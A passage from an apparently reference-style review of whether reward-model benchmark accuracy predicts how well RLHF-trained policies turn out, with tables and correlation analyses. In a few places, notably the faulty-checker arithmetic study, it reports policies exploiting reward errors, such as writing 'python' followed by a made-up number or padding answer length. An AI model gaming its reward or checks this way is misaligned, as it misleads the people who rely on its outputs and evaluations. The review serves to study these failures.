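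The plateau may look flatter than it is because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each reward model, over several training settings. A policy that improved steadily to 60 would get the same result as one that peaked at 60 early and then deteriorated. A developer can also choose the best checkpoint, but needs a good outside test to know when to stop.

### Earlier signs of the same pattern

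According to Malik and colleagues, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Hamish Ivison, Yizhong Wang and colleagues, 2024) had similarly found that reward models with different scores on accuracy benchmarks did about equally well in PPO.

An older comparison at Google suggests the same conclusion. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could replace human labellers. They trained some reward models on human preferences and others on preferences generated by PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, then used each reward model to train a small PaLM 2 policy by reinforcement learning. For summarising Reddit posts, they measured how accurately the reward models predicted held-out human preferences and how often people preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's.

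| Source of the labels | Reward model accuracy | Win rate over the starting model | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

Win r's rose with reward model accuracy, but a 13-point increase in accuracy raised the win rate by only five points, or two after an adjustment for the trained policies' longer summaries. Neither the increase in win rate from 68% to 71% nor the one from 71% to 73% was statistically significant.

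On other tasks, the more accurate reward model did not train a better policy. The reward model trained on human labels was 76.0% accurate at judging helpful replies, against 67.8% for the one trained on PaLM 2's labels, but people liked the two resulting policies equally. For harmless replies, the accuracies were 72.1% and 69.7%, but people rated 76% of replies harmless when the policy's reward model used human labels and 88% when it used PaLM 2's.

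Part of the explanation may be that the accuracy test favoured the human-trained reward models. Their training labels came from the same dataset as the test labels, so they could learn the habits of those particular labellers, which would raise their accuracy without making them better at training a language model.

In the clearest reversal, the less accurate of two reward models for summaries trained the better policy. Both learned from PaLM 2's labels. The first used labels from a short prompt that asked only which summary was better, and it was 77.9% accurate. The second used labels from a detailed prompt that asked PaLM 2 to reason first, and it was 74.2% accurate, even though its labels agreed with people more often (78.0% of the time, against 76.1% for the short prompt). Lee and colleagues warn that this compares only two policies, so it shows that a reversal can happen but not how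 often.

### The best scores and some of the worst policies

The remaining five reward models in the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues scored well on benchmarks but were poorly matched to the policy. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model, while the policy was a Tulu model. The other two started from Tulu but were trained only on the Skywork preference data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO.

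The five reward models had RewardBench 2 scores between 65.8 and 72.6, and the policies trained with them scored between 54.5 and 58.5. The reward model with the highest score of all 17, 72.6, produced the policy that scored 54.5, only 0.4 above the starting model. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a gain of 6.1.

Seven of the 17 runs allow a fairly clean comparison, because their reward models had the same learning rate and made one pass through the data. They differ only in the base model and the preference data:

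| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
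| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

With both sets of preference data, changing the base from Tulu to Llama raised the benchmark score by four or five points and lowered the PPO result by about the same amount. With Tulu data alone, the same change raised the benchmark score by about ten points and lowered the PPO result by three or four. This happened even though both bases started from the same pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B model and differ only in their later training.

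The reward model's training data mattered less. A reward model trained only on Skywork data scored higher on the benchmark than one trained only on Tulu data, but the policy it produced was one or two points worse. Adding Skywork data to Tulu data did not make the policy worse, so the drop seems to come from leaving out the relevant prompts.

The Llama-based reward models were poor at training the Tulu model, even though they could judge its ordinary output well. In the best-of-16 test, they were the best of all 17 reward models at choosing among its responses. The PPO figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, and for the 72.6 reward model even that checkpoint was barely better than the starting model. If the policy did improve before it learned to exploit the reward model's errors, the improvement was very brief or very slight.

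Malik and colleagues checked whether a poor setting of the KL penalty explained the gap. They repeated these runs with β lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. They also found that reward models rank responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards responses like Llama's, but nobody has shown that this causes the drop. Such a drop is possible in theory, because Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model for one policy need not be the best for another.

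A reward model that shares a policy's lineage does not always improve the policy, and a shared lineage is not always necessary. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B shared its Llama 3.1 base with the policy but brought no improvement. Nvidia has had good results with a reward model and a policy from different generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The experiment with 17 reward models also covers only one family of models, because they all had to use the policy's tokenizer, the component that splits text into units.

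### How the choice of models changes a correlation

A single correlation can't describe results like these, because it depends heavily on which reward models the experimenter includes. The figures below are this reference's own calculations from the scores Malik and colleagues published for their 17 reward models.

| Reward models included | RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 and PPO |
|---|---|---|
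| All 17 | +0.91 | +0.72 |
| 14, without the three bad ones | +0.65 | −0.72 |
| The 9 decent, well-matched ones | +0.71 | −0.26 |

The same benchmark, policy and training method give a strong positive correlation with PPO results, an equally strong negative one, or a weak one.

One reward model accounts for most of the +0.72 correlation. Calculating a Pearson correlation involves multiplying each reward model's distance from the average score by its policy's distance from the average result, then adding up the products. The reward model with a score of 6.1 is 50.5 points below the average score, and its policy is 19.1 points below the average result, so it contributes 966 of the total of 1,118 for all 17 models. Without it, the correlation drops from 0.72 to 0.21.

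Removing the other two bad models makes the correlation negative, because the main contrast left is between well-matched and mismatched reward models. The nine well-matched models average 60.6 on the benchmark and 60.1 in PPO, while the five mismatched ones average 69.4 on the benchmark and 56.4 in PPO. Higher scores go with worse policies in this set because the team happened to include several high-scoring mismatched models. With one instead of five, the correlation would have been much closer to zero.

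Among the nine well-matched models, the correlation of −0.26 has a 95% interval from about −0.8 to +0.5, so even its sign is uncertain. These models' benchmark scores still vary by almost 19 points, but their PPO results hardly vary, which leaves little for any benchmark to predict.

Each row applies to a different use of the benchmark. The top row is relevant to someone who wants to catch broken reward models, which the benchmark does well. The middle row is closest to the situation of someone choosing from a public leaderboard, where the models have many origins. The bottom row applies to a team that has trained several reward models from its own policy, and these data give that team no reason to prefer the one with the highest score.

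The benchmark's correlation with best-of-16 performance holds up much better. It also falls without the bad models, from 0.91 to 0.65, but stays clearly positive. The correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models is probably also high partly because those models vary widely in quality.

Malik and colleagues also tested their 17 reward models on the older benchmarks. Among the 14 decent ones, higher scores went with worse PPO results, as they did on RewardBench 2. The correlation is −0.81 for RewardBench, −0.72 for RM-Bench, −0.72 for PPE's correctness pairs and −0.29 for PPE's human votes. The human votes have the least negative correlation, which agrees with Frick and colleagues' finding that they were the better predictor.

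### RewardBench in a production pipeline

Nvidia used RewardBench as its main guide to choosing a reward model when it trained models for release with reinforcement learning, as Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nemotron-Cascade*. The team found that reward models with low scores usually led to poor policies, but that the one with the highest score didn't necessarily lead to the best policy. They blame both the benchmark and the randomness of training.

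The team compared reward models of four sizes, all built on Qwen2.5 models. RewardBench scores rose with size. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 92.0, the next two scored 93.2 and 93.6, and the largest, with 72 billion, scored 95.2. The team used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy, then tested the trained policies on Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges responses to difficult user requests.

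The largest reward model produced the best style-adjusted Arena-Hard results. Training with it also gave a score about three points higher on a maths competition than training with the smallest, while coding results differed by less than one point. So RewardBench ranked the largest and smallest models correctly. Wang and colleagues still conclude that a higher score doesn't always mean a better policy, and suggest that differences between scores above 90 matter little.

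The reward models differed in how they affected training. With the smallest one, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, and much of its apparent progress on Arena-Hard disappeared after the adjustment for style. With the largest one, response lengths stayed much steadier. In early experiments with the smallest reward model, training remained stable for only 350 steps, and the team needed several extra safeguards to extend this to 950. The largest reward model needed none of them. A reader could not have predicted these differences from a three-point gap on RewardBench.

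These results also bear on the effects Malik and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues report that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so they used only prompts from that data. This supports the idea that prompts should match the reward model's training data. However, their main 8-billion-parameter policy was derived from a Qwen3 base model and the reward model from Qwen2.5, and training still raised the policy's Arena-Hard score from 70 to about 91. A reward model from another generation can evidently work very well, at least when it is much larger than the policy and has seen similar prompts.

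### Is accuracy necessary but not sufficient?

Malik and colleagues conclude that a good accuracy score is a "prerequisite" for strong RLHF training but is not sufficient on its own.

A high benchmark score almost certainly isn't enough for a reward model to train a language model well. Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench 2 score barely improved its policy. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, four of nine reward models with good RewardBench scores produced no measurable improvement.

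The claim that accuracy is necessary needs qualification. In the PPO runs, the three reward models with scores below 42 all produced worse policies than the nine well-matched ones. But these three had learned from reversed labels, so the experiment didn't test ordinary weak reward models. The one that scored 41.4 still produced more than a third of the usual gain. The full gain appears somewhere between 41.4 and 49.8, but nobody tested a reward model in that range.

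The score a reward model needs to train a good policy also seems to be low. A reward model that scored 49.8 on RewardBench 2, failing about half the benchmark, trained a policy as good as any other in the experiment. The leading models on that benchmark score over 80.

The kind of accuracy also matters. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B matched only 59.1% of PPE's human votes, slightly fewer than the rule that always picks the longer response, but it ranked second on the correctness pairs. It trained the fourth-best of the nine policies, which clearly improved on the starting model. A developer choosing by correctness would therefore have kept a reward model that poor agreement with human votes would have ruled out.

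## What do experiments with a known true reward add?

Human votes and standard tests are noisy measures of how good a trained policy is. They also can't show how good the policy would have been if the reward model had made no mistakes.

Some researchers treat one reward model's scores as the true reward, which they call the gold reward. This model can score any number of responses, and it always gives the same response the same score. Researchers can measure how often another reward model agrees with the gold reward, how much gold reward a policy gains from training with that other model, and how much it would have gained from training with the gold reward itself. The gap between the two gains is the loss caused by the imperfect reward model. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a gold reward in 2022 to study overoptimisation.

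### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used this design to test whether pairwise accuracy predicts the loss. They took about 105,000 preference pairs from public datasets and made ten versions, swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a different share of randomly selected pairs each time. They trained one reward model on each version. All ten reward models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as did the policy.

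The team used each of ten reward models to pick the best of 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 RewardBench prompts (best-of-N) and to train the policy using PPO with no KL penalty. Each reward model then served as the gold reward for the other nine, which gives 90 pairs of a gold reward and an imperfect one. An imperfect reward's accuracy is how often it orders two responses the same way the gold reward does.

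To measure the loss, Wen and colleagues defined the normalised drop ratio:

ratio = ( J(π) − J(π₀) ) / ( J(π*) − J(π₀) ).

J is the average gold reward of a policy's responses. π₀ is the starting model, π is the policy trained with the imperfect reward model, and π* is the policy trained with the gold reward under the same settings.

Suppose the starting model averages a gold reward of 1.0, training with the gold reward raises this to 3.0, and training with the imperfect reward model raises it to 2.5. The ratio is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75, so the imperfect reward model produced three quarters of the gain from the gold reward. If training with the imperfect reward model had instead lowered the average to 0.6, the ratio would be −0.2. Despite the name, a higher ratio means a smaller loss.

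The division accounts for the different scales of the ten gold rewards. Multiplying every gold score by ten, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change the ratio.

### How closely did accuracy track the loss?

Accuracy was a moderately good predictor of the ratio, and a better one for best-of-N than for PPO:

| Agreement between accuracy and the drop ratio | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
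| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate reward model | 0.63 | 0.52 |

If there are no ties, the Kendall figures mean that the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result in about 83% of pairs with best-of-N and 73% with PPO.

The last row shows how well accuracy identifies the reward model that trains the best policy. For each gold reward, the team took the most accurate of the other nine reward models and ranked its policy among the nine. First place scores 1, second 1/2, third 1/3, and so on. Picking at random would average about 0.31, so accuracy clearly helps, but the score of 0.52 is roughly what a developer would get by always picking the second-best policy.

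Reward models with similar accuracy often gave very different results. Accuracy can't fully predict these results because it stays the same when two reward models swap roles. If reward model A agrees with B on 80% of pairs, the accuracy is 80% whichever of them is the gold reward. In the results of Wen and colleagues, however, swapping the two roles often changed the drop ratio, and the most extreme values came from PPO.

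The 90 pairs are much weaker evidence than 90 separate experiments because they come from only ten reward models and ten PPO policies. Each policy enters 18 of the ratios, nine times as π and nine times as π*, so one lucky or unlucky training run affects a fifth of the data.

The set-up also made it easier for accuracy to predict training results. Every reward model had the same base model and training prompts as the policy, so the mismatches that accompanied Malik and colleagues' worst PPO results couldn't arise.

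### Which test pairs predict best?

Because the gold reward can label any response for nothing, Wen and colleagues could build new test sets and see which ones predicted the loss best. They first checked whether test responses should come from the model that is going to be trained. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Source of the test responses | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (the policy's starting model) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
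| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RewardBench's original mix | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Test sets built from the policy's own responses predicted best-of-N results worst and PPO results best. Their lead in PPO is small, given that the correlations for single-model test sets varied by about 0.04 when the team drew new responses. The responses also came from the policy before training. A policy may write quite differently after PPO without a KL penalty, and this experiment doesn't test whether those later responses would make a better benchmark.

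The quality of the test responses mattered more than their source. The team ranked many responses to each prompt by gold reward, then built test sets from particular parts of the ranking. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted the loss best when the better response came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, the most useful pairs combined a top-ranked response with a middle-ranked one. The team's explanation is that PPO changes the policy more than best-of-N does, so the policy ends up producing high-ranked responses, which the reward model has to judge correctly. If so, a benchmark that pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, as much of RewardBench's Chat area does, tests the wrong part of the range for PPO.

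The type of prompt also mattered. In best-of-N, the loss on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths prompts, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy in the other areas. In PPO, the loss on maths prompts had a correlation of just 0.15 with accuracy on maths prompts, compared with 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO, which seems likely, since a single policy learns from all of them at once.

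They also had GPT-4o replace a growing share of the test prompts with either a rewording or a new prompt of the same type. The correlation for best-of-N held up fairly well under rewording, but for PPO it kept falling as more prompts changed. A developer who uses a public benchmark is in a worse position, because the benchmark's prompts may have little in common with the ones used in training.

Using more responses per prompt slightly strengthened the correlation between accuracy and the loss. With two responses per prompt, the correlation averaged 0.64 for both methods. With five, which make ten pairs, it averaged 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.67 for PPO. The clearer benefit was that with five responses, the correlation varied less than half as much from one test set to another. Replacing accuracy with other ways of comparing two rankings raised the correlation by at most another 0.02.

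Labeling five responses per prompt takes more work than labeling two, so the team also compared test sets that required equal work. With the total number of responses fixed, adding responses per prompt was generally better than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. With the number of human comparisons fixed, and with simulated annotators who sometimes made mistakes, extra responses per prompt slightly improved predictions of best-of-N results but had no significant effect on predictions of PPO results.

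### Random errors and systematic ones

The experiment's main weakness is that it makes reward models imperfect by flipping labels at random, which doesn't teach them a new bias, such as a preference for long answers. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 73% of the time, and a researcher flips 20% of the labels. About 64% of the labels still favour A, but the best-fitting gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.0 to 0.57. Flipping fewer than half of the labels never changes which response most labels favour, so with unlimited data the reward model would still learn the right order, with smaller gaps. With limited data it also makes scattered mistakes. The smaller gaps are also a complication, because Razin and colleagues show that the spread of the scores affects how fast a policy learns.

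Real reward models have biases, and a policy can learn to exploit them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic reward errors on decimal addition and subtraction, where the correct answer is always known. They trained policies with deliberately faulty answer checkers. When the checker accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones at random, training was mostly slower but reached about the same accuracy. When it accepted every response containing the word "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up number. Only 0.6% of its final answers were right, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Rewarding the word "Certainly" reduced accuracy less, to 64.3%, because the policy could open with that word and still solve the problem.

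The error rate did not predict the damage. In another test, the program accepted wrong answers close to the right one. When it accepted such answers only if they fell on one side of the right one, it made fewer errors at the start of training, but the policy ended up worse.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers in *Checking the Checkers* and also concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Policies can often withstand a lot of random error. In one of the studies, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, against 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped. Most of these studies cover right-or-wrong rewards, not learned preferences, so they apply to RLHF only by analogy. Still, they suggest that experiments with flipped labels make accuracy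 look more useful than it would with ordinary reward models.

Wen and colleagues partly checked this, though only with best-of-N. In one set of reward models they varied the size of the base model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and in another they varied the amount of training data. The correlation was much lower in the second set, possibly because its models were all very similar. They also had public reward models choose among 32 responses from Llama 3, and GPT-4o graded the choices. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to choose responses with better grades, but the grades again varied a lot between reward models of similar accuracy.

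*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker link in a newer reinforcement learning experiment. It trained four small policies with 13 existing reward models, repeating each run three times, and used ArmoRM as the gold reward. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 for all four policies and was negative in some settings. The drop from 0.61 in the experiment by Wen and colleagues is what one would expect when reward models differ in their biases and not just in their noise, but the two experiments also differ in other ways, including the algorithm (RLOO instead of PPO) and the policies.

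### PPO without a KL penalty

Few developers would run PPO without a KL penalty, so Wen and colleagues repeated the PPO runs with several penalties. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the drop ratio rose from 0.48 with no penalty to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 at 0.10. Leaving out the penalty therefore probably made accuracy look less useful than it is in normal PPO.

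The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the main experiment gave 0.61, not 0.48, with the same reward models and no penalty. The paper doesn't explain this 0.13 difference, which is two thirds as large as the apparent benefit of the penalty. Accuracy also became a worse guide to the single best reward model, as the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 with no penalty to 0.40 at a penalty of 0.05 and 0.38 at 0.10. The team argues that a penalty makes PPO more stable but limits how much a policy can gain, so the best reward model has less chance to stand out.

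### An accuracy paradox?

In their experiments for *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones.

Chen and colleagues used QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of long answers to ambiguous factual questions from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). They trained three kinds of reward model, all based on a small language model called Longformer, to score the relevance, factuality and completeness of an answer. They stopped training at different points to get reward models with a range of accuracies, then used these in PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older Google language model. They used three further reward models to evaluate the trained T5 models.

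| Quality scored | Training steps | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

For all three qualities and all three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a reward model with mid-range accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones keep training balanced.

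The table shows that the test was narrow. "Highly accurate" means 69% to 77%, and only the completeness figures are pairwise accuracies. The other two reward models label parts of an answer as right or wrong. In the factuality training data, 68% of the sentences have no error, so a model that always answered "no error" would score about 68% on similar data. The factuality accuracies range from slightly below that score to nine points above it.

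The policies were small, which limits how far the result applies. But their size probably doesn't explain the pattern, which was the same for T5-small as for T5-large, a model more than ten times its size. Three other features of the experiment could explain it.

One possible explanation is overtraining. The reward models differ in how long they trained, so the most accurate ones had probably also seen the data most often. With the batch size that Wu and colleagues used, 2,852 steps means about 24 passes through fewer than 3,000 examples. A reward model can memorise a lot over that many passes while its accuracy on new examples still rises slowly. The harm might come from the memorising, and a reward model that reached the same accuracy with more data might train a policy well.

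Early stopping is another possible explanation. Chen and colleagues ended a run if the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed a threshold, so different reward models may have trained their policies for different lengths of time. For factuality and completeness, the policy trained with the best reward model had moved further from the starting model, on average, than the one trained with the most accurate reward model. Some of its advantage could come from having changed more. For relevance, however, it had moved less.

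The choice of checkpoints is the most serious problem. The team tested the policies at regular intervals and plotted the best results as three-dimensional surfaces. The listed settings give a single random seed, whereas Wu and colleagues averaged three runs. If ten reward models were equally good and luck decided which one produced the best policy, the most accurate one would miss first place 90% of the time, and it would miss first place in all nine combinations of quality and policy size about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Researchers would need repeated runs to rule out chance as the cause of this kind of "paradox".

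The judges' scores aren't conclusive either, because the judges are less than one percentage point more accurate than the best reward models they are checking. Each judge also scores only one quality, and improving one quality can worsen another. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward from training, the completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74, but the relevance score halved and the answers became 76% longer. A policy that scores higher on one quality may therefore give worse answers overall.

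Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report a more recent case of the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a generative reward model to choose between two stories and saved checkpoints along the way. A checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better story-writing policy than a later one with 82.3%. This makes it more believable that a reward model's last few points of accuracy can be useless or harmful for training a policy, although the comparison again rests on individual checkpoints.

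### When the gold reward is wrong

All of these experiments except the arithmetic one use a learned model as the true reward, so their results are exact for that model's preferences but not for people's.

The gold rewards can be quite poor. In half of the 90 pairs that Wen and colleagues studied, the gold reward was trained on noisier labels than the reward model under test. ArmoRM, the gold reward that Shang and colleagues used, barely beat the length rule on PPE's human votes. But Shang and colleagues found similar trends with a different gold reward and with a GPT model as the judge, so their result doesn't depend on ArmoRM alone.

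The choice of gold reward can also change the outcome. When Wen and colleagues used the reward model with no flipped labels as the gold reward, stronger best-of-N selection hardly ever reduced the gold reward. When they instead used the model with 15% of its labels flipped, stronger selection eventually reduced the gold reward for nearly all the other reward models.

Raychev and colleagues show how misleading a gold reward can be when it is itself a learned model. Theirs was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes, and it was right 79% of the time. They used it to compare reward models that reason before giving a verdict with ones that answer immediately. The reasoning models were more accurate at every size, but the gold reward scored the policies trained with the immediate ones higher in seven of eight matched comparisons.

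The gold reward was also a model that answers immediately, built from the same Qwen3 family, so it may have shared some biases with the reward models that came out ahead. When the team used a different and much larger Qwen3 model to compare the stories, it picked the policies trained by the immediate models in 42 of 80 cases, barely more than half. In one of the settings where the gold reward scored the immediate model's policy clearly higher, 94% of that policy's stories began with the same line.

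## Why can a reward model that ranks well still train slowly?

A policy learns from the differences between the scores of its own responses. If a reward model ranks those responses correctly but gives them almost the same score, the policy barely changes, even though the reward model's accuracy is perfect. Razin and colleagues proved versions of this claim for idealised training and tested it on policies of up to about 3 billion parameters. The experiments are less conclusive than the proofs, and some training algorithms partly solve the problem.

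### Reward variance

For a given prompt, reward variance is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to responses drawn from the policy:

reward variance = average of ( r(x, y) − average score )².

Reward variance equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently drawn responses, so unlike pairwise accuracy, it depends on how far apart the scores are.

Responses that the policy writes often count for more, so the same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another. Take two invented reward models, one with evenly spaced scores and one with lopsided scores, and two policies that write the same three responses at different rates:

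| Response | Even scores | Lopsided scores | How often policy 1 writes it | How often policy 2 writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 1.00 | 0.05 | 49% | 2% |
| B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49% | 49% |
| C (worst) | −1.00 | −1.00 | 2% | 49% |

Both reward models rank the three responses correctly. For policy 1, the even scores have a variance of 0.29 and the lopsided scores have a variance of 0.02, about 14 times lower. The lopsided model clearly separates C from the other responses, but policy 1 hardly ever writes C. Policy 2 writes C about half the time, so its variances are closer, at 0.29 for the even scores and 0.25 for the lopsided scores.

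### How small gaps slow a policy down

A softmax policy assigns each response a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest case, where training can adjust each logit separately, it raises a response's logit at a rate equal to the response's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average.

Suppose there are only two responses. The policy writes A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and A scores higher by a gap g. A beats the average by (1 − p)g, so its logit rises at the rate

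p(1 − p)g.

The reward variance is p(1 − p)g², so the gradient and the variance shrink together as the two scores converge. The last column of this table gives the time that A's probability takes to rise from 50% to 90%, if training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps:

| Gap between the scores | Gradient at p = 50% | Reward variance at p = 50% | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.6 |
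| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 | 664 |

The reward model ranks A and B correctly in every row. In this example, a developer could multiply all the scores by 100, but that works much less well in real training.

### What the theorems prove

Razin and colleagues prove three theorems, all assuming exact gradients and tiny steps. Real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses, which adds noise. The first theorem covers any language model that generates text token by token using a softmax. The second and third assume a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for each complete response. Unlike a real language model, a tabular policy can't apply what it learns about one response to similar ones.

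The first theorem sets a minimum on the time a policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount. As the average reward variance over the training prompts falls, this minimum grows at least as fast as that variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is at least 10 times longer. The result holds for both the true reward and the reward model's own score, with or without a KL penalty. The proof shows that low variance makes the higher derivatives small as well as the starting gradient, which is necessary because a gradient that starts small could still grow quickly during training.

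Under these assumptions, training is slow whenever variance is low, but it may also be slow when variance is high. The theorem doesn't give a useful estimate of how long a real run will take, because its formula divides by 8L², where L is the maximum length of a response. For responses of up to 512 tokens, 8L² is about two million. The formula also divides by the square of a term for how much the policy's logits change when its parameters change. If this term grew a lot during training, it could offset some of the harm from low variance.

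According to the second theorem, a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that is nearly always wrong. The proof constructs both reward models for a single prompt. The accurate one ranks all the responses correctly, but its scores fall within a tiny range. The inaccurate one gives a single good response a score of 1, gives every other response a score near zero, and ranks those others in the wrong order. If there are 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, yet it trains the policy quickly because the one response that stands out is a good one.

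The guarantee of fast training requires a small KL penalty. It also requires a policy that already writes the good response reasonably often, because the bound on training time grows in inverse proportion to that response's starting probability. The theorem shows only that such reward models exist. As Razin and colleagues point out, there are fast and slow reward models at almost every level of accuracy, so the theorem is no reason to prefer an inaccurate one.

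The third theorem shows that different starting policies can learn faster from different reward models. Suppose there are two good responses, and each of two reward models gives a different one a score of 1 and everything else −1. A policy that often writes the first response learns quickly from the first reward model but very slowly from the second, because nearly everything it writes gets the same score from the second. For a policy that often writes the second response, the reverse is true. The theorem holds even when both policies start with the same average true reward, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. The theorem is compatible with the effect of shared lineage that Malik and colleagues found in PPO, but it doesn't show that low reward variance caused that effect.

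### The Pythia experiment

For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues taught Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, to follow instructions before reinforcement learning. They used ArmoRM as the gold reward and trained five reward models on preference pairs it had labelled. They varied the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy's own responses. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models.

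They made a sixth reward model by multiplying the gold reward's scores by 0.001 on half the training prompts. This doesn't change how the responses to any prompt rank, so the reward model is still perfectly accurate. They then trained the policy with each reward model, using RLOO with two responses per prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
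| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The team first rescaled each reward model so that its scores had a standard deviation of 1 over a sample of 5,000 responses to 500 prompts, so the variances in the table can be read as shares of the total. About 63% of the variance in the first model's scores is between responses to the same prompt, compared with only 26% for the gold reward. The rest is between prompts. RLOO compares responses to the same prompt, so the policy learns nothing from differences between prompts.

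Training with the shrunken gold reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of on-policy pairs correctly. But the shrunken reward's scores were a thousand times smaller on half the prompts, so the policy got almost no feedback on those prompts. Slower training is therefore hardly surprising, which limits what this result shows. The team did find similar trends when it varied the share of prompts and the shrinking factor.

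A more natural comparison is with the unmodified gold reward. At first, training on a learned reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, even though the learned model was an imperfect substitute.

After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The average of reward variance and both accuracies had the highest correlation, 0.94. This makes sense because a policy needs a reward that it can increase quickly and that also tracks the gold reward.

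These correlations come from only six reward models. If the models were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 0.07 to 0.98 for variance, −0.89 to 0.69 for on-policy accuracy, and 0.54 to 0.99 for the combination.

Another problem is that variance and on-policy accuracy put the five models the team trained in exactly the same order, with a correlation above 0.99, so these models can't show which of the two matters. Only the shrunken gold reward separates the two properties, and the team designed it to have perfect accuracy and low variance.

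The results were weaker when the team repeated the experiment with a smaller policy. These are the Pearson correlations after one epoch, again with six reward models each time:

| Setting | Variance and gain in the reward model's own score | Variance and gain in gold reward | On-policy accuracy and gain in gold reward | Combined measure and gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
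| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, another gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, another way of rescaling the scores | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

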